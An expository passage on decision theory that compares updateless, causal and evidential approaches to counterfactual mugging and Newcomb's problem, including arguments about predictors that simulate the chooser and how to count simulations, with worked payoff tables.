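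Keeping to earlier plans also has less admirable uses. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who threatens to hunt down and beat up anyone who steals from them. If a thief takes something small, CDT recommends letting it go, since revenge would only add to the loss. UDT recommends carrying out the threat if the policy deters enough thieves. Backward induction rejects such plans because it requires each move to be the best one available when the player makes it.

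### When payers win on both sides of the coin

In a symmetric version, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 richer in the actual world, so the argument that nobody there benefits from paying doesn't apply. This version counts against the principle that an agent can ignore what they would have done in situations they now know to be unreal, because the agent's reward on tails depends on what they would have done on heads.

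It doesn't follow that the agent should pay in Nesov's original case. In the modified case, paying on tails is good evidence that the agent would also have paid on heads, and so will get $10,000. An evidential theorist can pay for that reason, as they take one box in Newcomb's problem, without caring about money in the other branch. They refuse in the original case because paying there is not evidence of any actual reward. CDT recommends refusing in both cases because the payment can't influence the predictor's forecast about the other side.

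Changing the amounts weakens the link between the two choices. If the predictor asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, an agent might pay one and refuse the other.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,800 | $9,850 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$200 | $4,900 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 | $0 |

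If the agent treats their choices on heads and tails as independent, each payment produces a reward only on the side that didn't come up. Each request for payment is then a separate counterfactual mugging, and an agent who refuses both gets nothing in either case. UDT recommends paying both, which leaves the agent nearly $10,000 better off whichever way the coin lands. This is a better argument for UDT than the original case, but a person who refuses can reply that paying on tails still costs $200 and that the reward comes from what they would have done on heads. The choices on heads and tails form a prisoner's dilemma, because refusing is better for the agent on each side taken alone, yet the agent ends up with more on both sides by always paying than by always refusing.

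### A predictor who rewards refusers

A commenter on Nesov's post adds a second predictor, called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Nesov's predictor and nothing to people who would have paid. No-mega doesn't ask the agent for anything. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Nesov's predictor otherwise. Before the meeting, the two policies are worth:

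- Pay on tails: (1 − *p*) × 4,950
- Refuse on tails: *p* × 10,000

Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. If the two predictors are equally likely, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000.

An agent who follows UDT can't easily dismiss No-mega as irrelevant once Nesov's predictor has appeared and asked for the money, because the agent still gives weight to heads even though the coin toss is also over. If the agent judges policies by credences that included both predictors, it should refuse to pay even though it has met the one who rewards payers. A supporter of UDT can accept this and add that No-mega is much less likely in any sensible prior. That defends paying in Nesov's case, but only by relying on a judgement about which predictors people are likely to meet.

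### Which credences to judge a policy by

The answer to Nesov's question depends on the prior probability of heads, *h*. Paying has an expected value of 10,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*), which is positive if *h* is above 1 in 101, as it is for a fair coin. But if the agent's prior already includes the fact that the coin lands tails, UDT recommends refusing, as CDT does.

For a coin tossed a moment ago, it is natural to use the probabilities from just before the toss, but other cases have no such moment. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* replaces the coin with a marble that has been in an urn all along. If the marble is red, the predictor gives the agent 1,000 units of utility, provided the agent would have given up 1,000 units if it were blue. The marble is blue. With a prior probability *r* of red, giving up the 1,000 units is worth 1,000*r* − 1,000(1 − *r*), so the agent should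 do it only if *r* is above one half. But the agent has studied the urn for years, and their credence in red has been above one half at some times and below it at others. UDT's formula doesn't determine which of those credences to use.

Meacham considers several answers. Using the first credences the agent ever had seems arbitrary, and he prefers the credences that the agent ought to have with no evidence at all. Another possibility is the initial credences of an ideal person in the agent's situation. He also gives a version of his theory for agents who are unsure what their initial credences were:

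CoEU₂(S) = Σ cr(icᵢ) × [Σ icᵢ(w : S) × u(w)]

Here cr(icᵢ) is the agent's current credence that their initial credences were icᵢ, and u(w) is the utility they now assign to w. The inner sum is the strategy's value according to one possible set of initial credences, and the outer sum averages these values over all the sets. The agent can therefore apply the theory without remembering their initial credences, but this doesn't explain why those credences should guide what they do now.

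An agent's early credences may also leave out possibilities it hadn't thought of. *Embedded Agency* notes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. Macé and colleagues study what to do when it can't, using a game of chicken between a driver and a predictor. The predictor moves first, and normally swerves if it foresees that the driver won't. The driver gets −10 for a crash and −1 for swerving when the predictor doesn't. But a fraction *c* of predictors are crazy and never swerve. A policy of never swerving is therefore worth −10*c* to the driver, while a policy of swerving whenever the predictor doesn't is worth −1. Never swerving is the better policy if *c* is below one tenth.

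Suppose the driver planned never to swerve, without having thought of crazy predictors, and then sees the predictor drive straight on. A "closed-minded" driver keeps to the plan. An "open-minded" driver asks what prior they should have had if they had thought of crazy predictors, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. This differs from ordinary updating because the driver doesn't raise the probability of a crazy predictor because of what the predictor has just done. But a normal predictor who foresees an open-minded driver's change of mind can exploit it by driving straight on to cause it. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from such exploitation, and they prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior. In Nesov's case, their proposal implies that an agent who first thinks of No-mega while holding the $100 should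 reconsider paying, but should still give heads a probability of one half.

The prior is even harder to choose when the predictor uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it uses the 10,000th digit of pi, treating odd as heads and even as tails, and tells the agent that the digit is even. An agent who didn't know the digit beforehand might have given odd a probability of one half, and under that prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950. An agent whose prior included all of arithmetic would have given odd a probability of zero and would refuse to pay. The branch in which the agent gets $10,000 is mathematically impossible, so an updateless agent has to decide how much mathematics to leave out of its prior.

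## A chooser who may be a simulation

Causal theorists take both boxes because the forecast comes before the choice. But an agent can rely on that order only if they know they aren't a simulation used to make the forecast. Suppose the predictor scans the agent, simulates their thoughts in detail, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The simulated agent sees what look like two real boxes and hears that the forecast has already been made. An agent looking at the boxes then can't tell whether they are the real person, choosing after the forecast, or the simulated one, whose choice will determine it.

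In 2005 and 2006, Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal discussed the possibility that the agent is a simulation, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) credit them, among others, in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* An online post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, arrived at the idea independently. Choices in this account affect only later events, though some readers objected that it lets a choice influence the past. The simulated agent chooses, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and then the real agent chooses. The agent is only unsure of their place in this sequence. A commenter compares them to someone who knows they descend from a famous person but not whether they are the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

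### A choice that fills the box

Assume that a simulated agent would want the real person to get as much money as possible. The table shows what the real person receives.

| | You are real, simulation takes one box | You are real, simulation takes both | You are simulated, real person takes one box | You are simulated, real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
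| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better if you are real, and taking one is $1,000,000 better if you are simulated. Neither option is better in every column, so the dominance argument no longer applies. Let *s* be your credence that you are the simulation. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is:

*s* × 1,000,000 − (1 − *s*) × 1,000

The advantage is positive if *s* is above 1 in 1,001. With one real person and one simulation, a credence of one half seems natural, which makes the advantage $499,500.

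EDT also recommends one box. For a predictor with accuracy R, it puts the advantage of one-boxing at 999,000 × R. This is about twice the causal figure when R is close to 1, because EDT also treats the choice as evidence of what the other chooser does.

If the simulation never goes wrong, the two choosers always act alike, so half the cells in the table describe cases that will not happen. CDT still gives those cases weight, but deleting them no longer changes its recommendation.

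The reasoning also covers counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for $100 after tails and would have paid $10,000 on heads to someone it expected to pay. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast only if the coin lands heads, by simulating an agent who sees tails. An agent who sees tails may then be in that simulation, in which case the real coin landed heads. If the agent's credence in being simulated is *s*, the expected advantage of paying, in dollars, is *s* × 10,000 − (1 − *s*) × 100, which is positive if *s* is above 1 in 101. At a credence of one half the advantage is $4,950, which equals the expected value of a policy of paying, as calculated before the toss. If the predictor instead runs the simulation before every toss, a simulated payment earns the $10,000 only half the time, and the threshold rises to 1 in 51.

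So under this argument, CDT recommends paying without giving weight to a branch that the agent knows is unreal, because what the agent has seen doesn't rule out heads. A similar point applies to someone who sees $1,000,000 in a transparent box, if the predictor would show a simulation the same thing.

### Predictors who use statistics

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works, and that CDT recommends the right choice in each case. Neal thinks the long disagreement over Newcomb's problem persists because people haven't pictured it concretely. EDT recommends taking one box even when the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time, and a predictor could reach that accuracy with present-day methods.

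Neal's predictor sorts people into groups by facts such as their birthplace, their height and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor forecast the more common choice in each group, it would be right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can instead be right about 77% of the time for both by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

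To collect these figures, someone would have to watch people choose while they wrongly believed they faced a predictor with a proven record. Neal thinks this would be costly and unethical but quite possible.

Participants must also not know too much. If you know your group and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for that group, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, and EDT recommends taking both. But if you don't know your group, or have no reason to think it differs from the others, your choice can still be evidence. Private knowledge, such as a clever argument you have just thought of, may make you doubt that the predictor's record applies to you, though Neal shows that it doesn't have to.

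To argue for taking both boxes in such cases, Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves them all empty otherwise. You know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and you start out thinking these equally likely. If you consider yourself typical, taking one box should make you 80% confident that one-boxers are the majority. The evidential values are:

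- One box: 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,000
- Two boxes: 0.2 × 1,001,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 201,000

Within a population, either everyone's opaque box is full or nobody's is, so two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers. The large advantage EDT assigns to taking one box comes entirely from what the choice reveals about other people.

This example weakens the argument that one-boxers must be right because they get rich, but it doesn't settle the case with two groups, where one-boxers do average $770,000 and two-boxers $231,000. Neal attributes the difference to common causes, such as education or family background, that affect both how people in a group reason and what the predictor forecasts for them. As in the Better-Informed Self Argument, Neal reasons that you should take both boxes even if you don't know those causes, because you would take both if you did.

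Arif Ahmed rejects that last step. He argues that your choice is evidence about the box only until you learn the causes, so you face different problems before and after. Neal responds with a version of the smoking lesion case in which the lesion affects how people reason about whether to smoke. An evidential theorist would apparently pay for a test for the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which Neal finds clearly irrational. Paying does look like a waste of money, but it follows from the view Ahmed defends, so the example shows an unappealing consequence of that view more than it refutes it.

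### When prediction requires a simulation

Neal argues that statistics can't make a predictor nearly perfect, because someone's choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. To be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts and surroundings in detail. Neal assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which such a simulation would be conscious. The agent then can't tell whether they are the person or the simulation, so CDT recommends taking one box. If this is right, the strong intuition for one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor doesn't support EDT over CDT.

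Neal doesn't say how accurate predictions must be before they require simulation, and expects more detailed statistics to improve on the figures above. If statistics alone could reach 99% accuracy, Neal's argument would still favour taking both boxes. The argument therefore doesn't justify taking one box simply because the predictor is usually right.

Even a simulation might not always choose as the person would, because quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person's physical state, and nobody knows whether a rougher copy would be close enough. A computer program is easy to copy exactly, but Neal sets that case aside, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

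The argument also depends on whether simulations have experiences. If they don't, an agent who knows that she has experiences can conclude that she is real and take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, that perhaps an agent should identify with anything that is certain to act as she does, even a forecast in the predictor's mind that isn't literally a simulation. This would extend the argument to many more predictors, but a causal theorist can reply that a forecast that doesn't deliberate has no choice to make, so an agent who is deliberating couldn't be one.

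The argument for taking one box also requires a simulated agent to care about the real person, because the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the choice, before the simulated agent can spend any money. If a simulated you wouldn't care about the real person, you should choose as if you were real, and CDT again recommends two boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre because the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which one they are. Neal adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about their exact present self would have no reason to care about their own future either.

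People who think personal identity requires continuity can resist that comparison, because tomorrow's self develops from today's, whereas a copy runs alongside the original. Many people would refuse to die so that a replica could live. But the argument works even if you care very little about the real person. At a credence of one half, you only have to care about their money slightly more than a thousandth as much as your own.

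The argument doesn't apply if the agent knows that the predictor used another method, such as statistics or a mathematical proof about the agent's program, because the agent then knows that there was no simulated chooser. One objection is that a good decision theory shouldn't give different answers when the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are the same. A causal theorist can accept the difference, because the method affects what the choice causes. That position is consistent, but it means that the simulation argument doesn't help resolve the general dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers.

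An honest predictor might also try to restore the usual problem by telling the agent that they are real. But it couldn't truthfully tell the simulated agent the same thing, so the two conversations would differ. The forecast might then be less accurate, since many people would choose differently after hearing that they were real.

### How to count simulations

A credence of one half is harder to justify if the number of simulations can vary. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor with 75% accuracy that tosses a coin before each forecast. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the agent and follows the simulated choice, so there are two choosers instead of one.

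Halfing keeps the credence in tails at one half and divides it equally between the two choosers in that case, which gives a one-quarter chance of being simulated. Thirding gives equal credence to all three possible positions, which makes the chance one third. Both chances are far above 1 in 1,001, so with the usual prizes CDT recommends taking one box either way.

The method of counting matters when the prizes are closer together. Suppose the opaque box holds $2,500 when full and the transparent box still holds $1,000. A policy of taking one box averages 0.75 × 2,500 = $1,875, and a policy of taking both averages 0.25 × 2,500 + 1,000 = $1,625. The causal advantage of taking one box is:

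- Halfing: ¼ × 2,500 − ¾ × 1,000 = −$125
- Thirding: ⅓ × 2,500 − ⅔ × 1,000 = about $167

Only thirding leads CDT to the better policy. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed more generally that CDT combined with thirding always permits the policy that is best in advance, provided that everything that depends on the agent's choice does so through exact copies.

Thirding can still go wrong if the agent misjudges what each simulation influences. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging asks for $101 on tails and offers $100 on heads. It runs two simulations on heads and none on tails. An agent who hears the request should be two-thirds confident of being simulated, and might calculate that paying is worth ⅔ × 100 − ⅓ × 101 = $33. But someone who always pays loses $101 half the time and gains $100 otherwise, an average loss of 50 cents.

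One reply is that this calculation counts the reward twice. There are two simulated payments but only one $100 prize, so the simulations can't each bring about the whole prize alone. The value of paying depends on how the predictor combines the two results.

| The predictor gives the $100 if | Value of paying if the other simulation would pay | Value of paying if the other simulation would refuse |
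|---|---|---|
| A simulation chosen at random pays | −$0.33 | −$0.33 |
| Both simulations pay | $33.00 | −$33.67 |
| At least one simulation pays | −$33.67 | $33.00 |

When the predictor follows one simulation at random, careful accounting fixes the mistake and the agent refuses to pay. When both simulations have to pay, careful accounting fixes the mistake only for an agent who expects to refuse. An agent who expects to pay will think the other simulation will pay too, and therefore that their own payment secures the $100. This agent keeps paying and loses 50 cents a game on average.

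### Letting chance decide

If at least one simulation has to pay, the agent does best by randomising. Paying with a probability of 49.5% earns about $12.25 a game on average, because at least one simulation is likely to pay, while the real agent often keeps the $101.

Neal finds a similar result for Newcomb's problem. A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run three and follow the majority. Suppose the real agent and all three simulations take one box with the same probability *p*. You have a one-quarter chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. You have a three-quarters chance of being simulated, but then your choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree. The advantage of taking one box is:

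¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 − ¼ × 1,000

This is zero when *p* is about 0.99983. If *p* were higher, the other simulations would be so likely to agree that you would do better to take both boxes in case you were real. If it were slightly lower, your vote would matter often enough to make taking one box better. An agent who randomises at this rate expects about eight cents more than the $1,000,000 they would get by always taking one box. Neal uses this small gain to refute the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who must make one choice.

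The formula is also negative when *p* is zero. If the other simulations are certain to take both boxes, a single vote can't change the majority. Under CDT, an agent who is sure of taking both boxes should therefore do so, even though this leaves them with $1,000. The agent has to be extremely sure, because taking one box becomes the better choice once *p* is above about 1 in 6,000. With a single simulation, even an agent who is sure of taking both boxes would have a causal reason to take one box instead.

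Cooper and colleagues explain why CDT can permit such different policies. Under thirding, it permits any policy that a small shift towards one of the acts wouldn't improve. The best policy always passes this test, but a policy that is better only than similar ones can pass it too.

They also extend the method to agents who are merely similar. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug making her forget the first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. In one version, Theodora's behaviour depends on Dorothea's exactly as if, before each choice, Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times out of six. Dorothea can therefore reason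 as if there were six simulations and one real Dorothea.

CDT then permits three policies.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| About 36% | 1.68 |
| About 88% | 2.19 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy, and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst. CDT permits the worst policy because an agent who expects to follow it finds the two acts equally good. So an agent who already follows the best policy can use CDT to justify it, but following CDT doesn't always lead an agent to that policy.

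Cooper and colleagues' method works only if the behaviour of everyone who depends on the agent changes smoothly as the agent's policy changes. They prove that when this behaviour can jump, CDT sometimes can't permit the best policy under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. The first is that the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, and recognises that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to do it. The second is that the agent gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.
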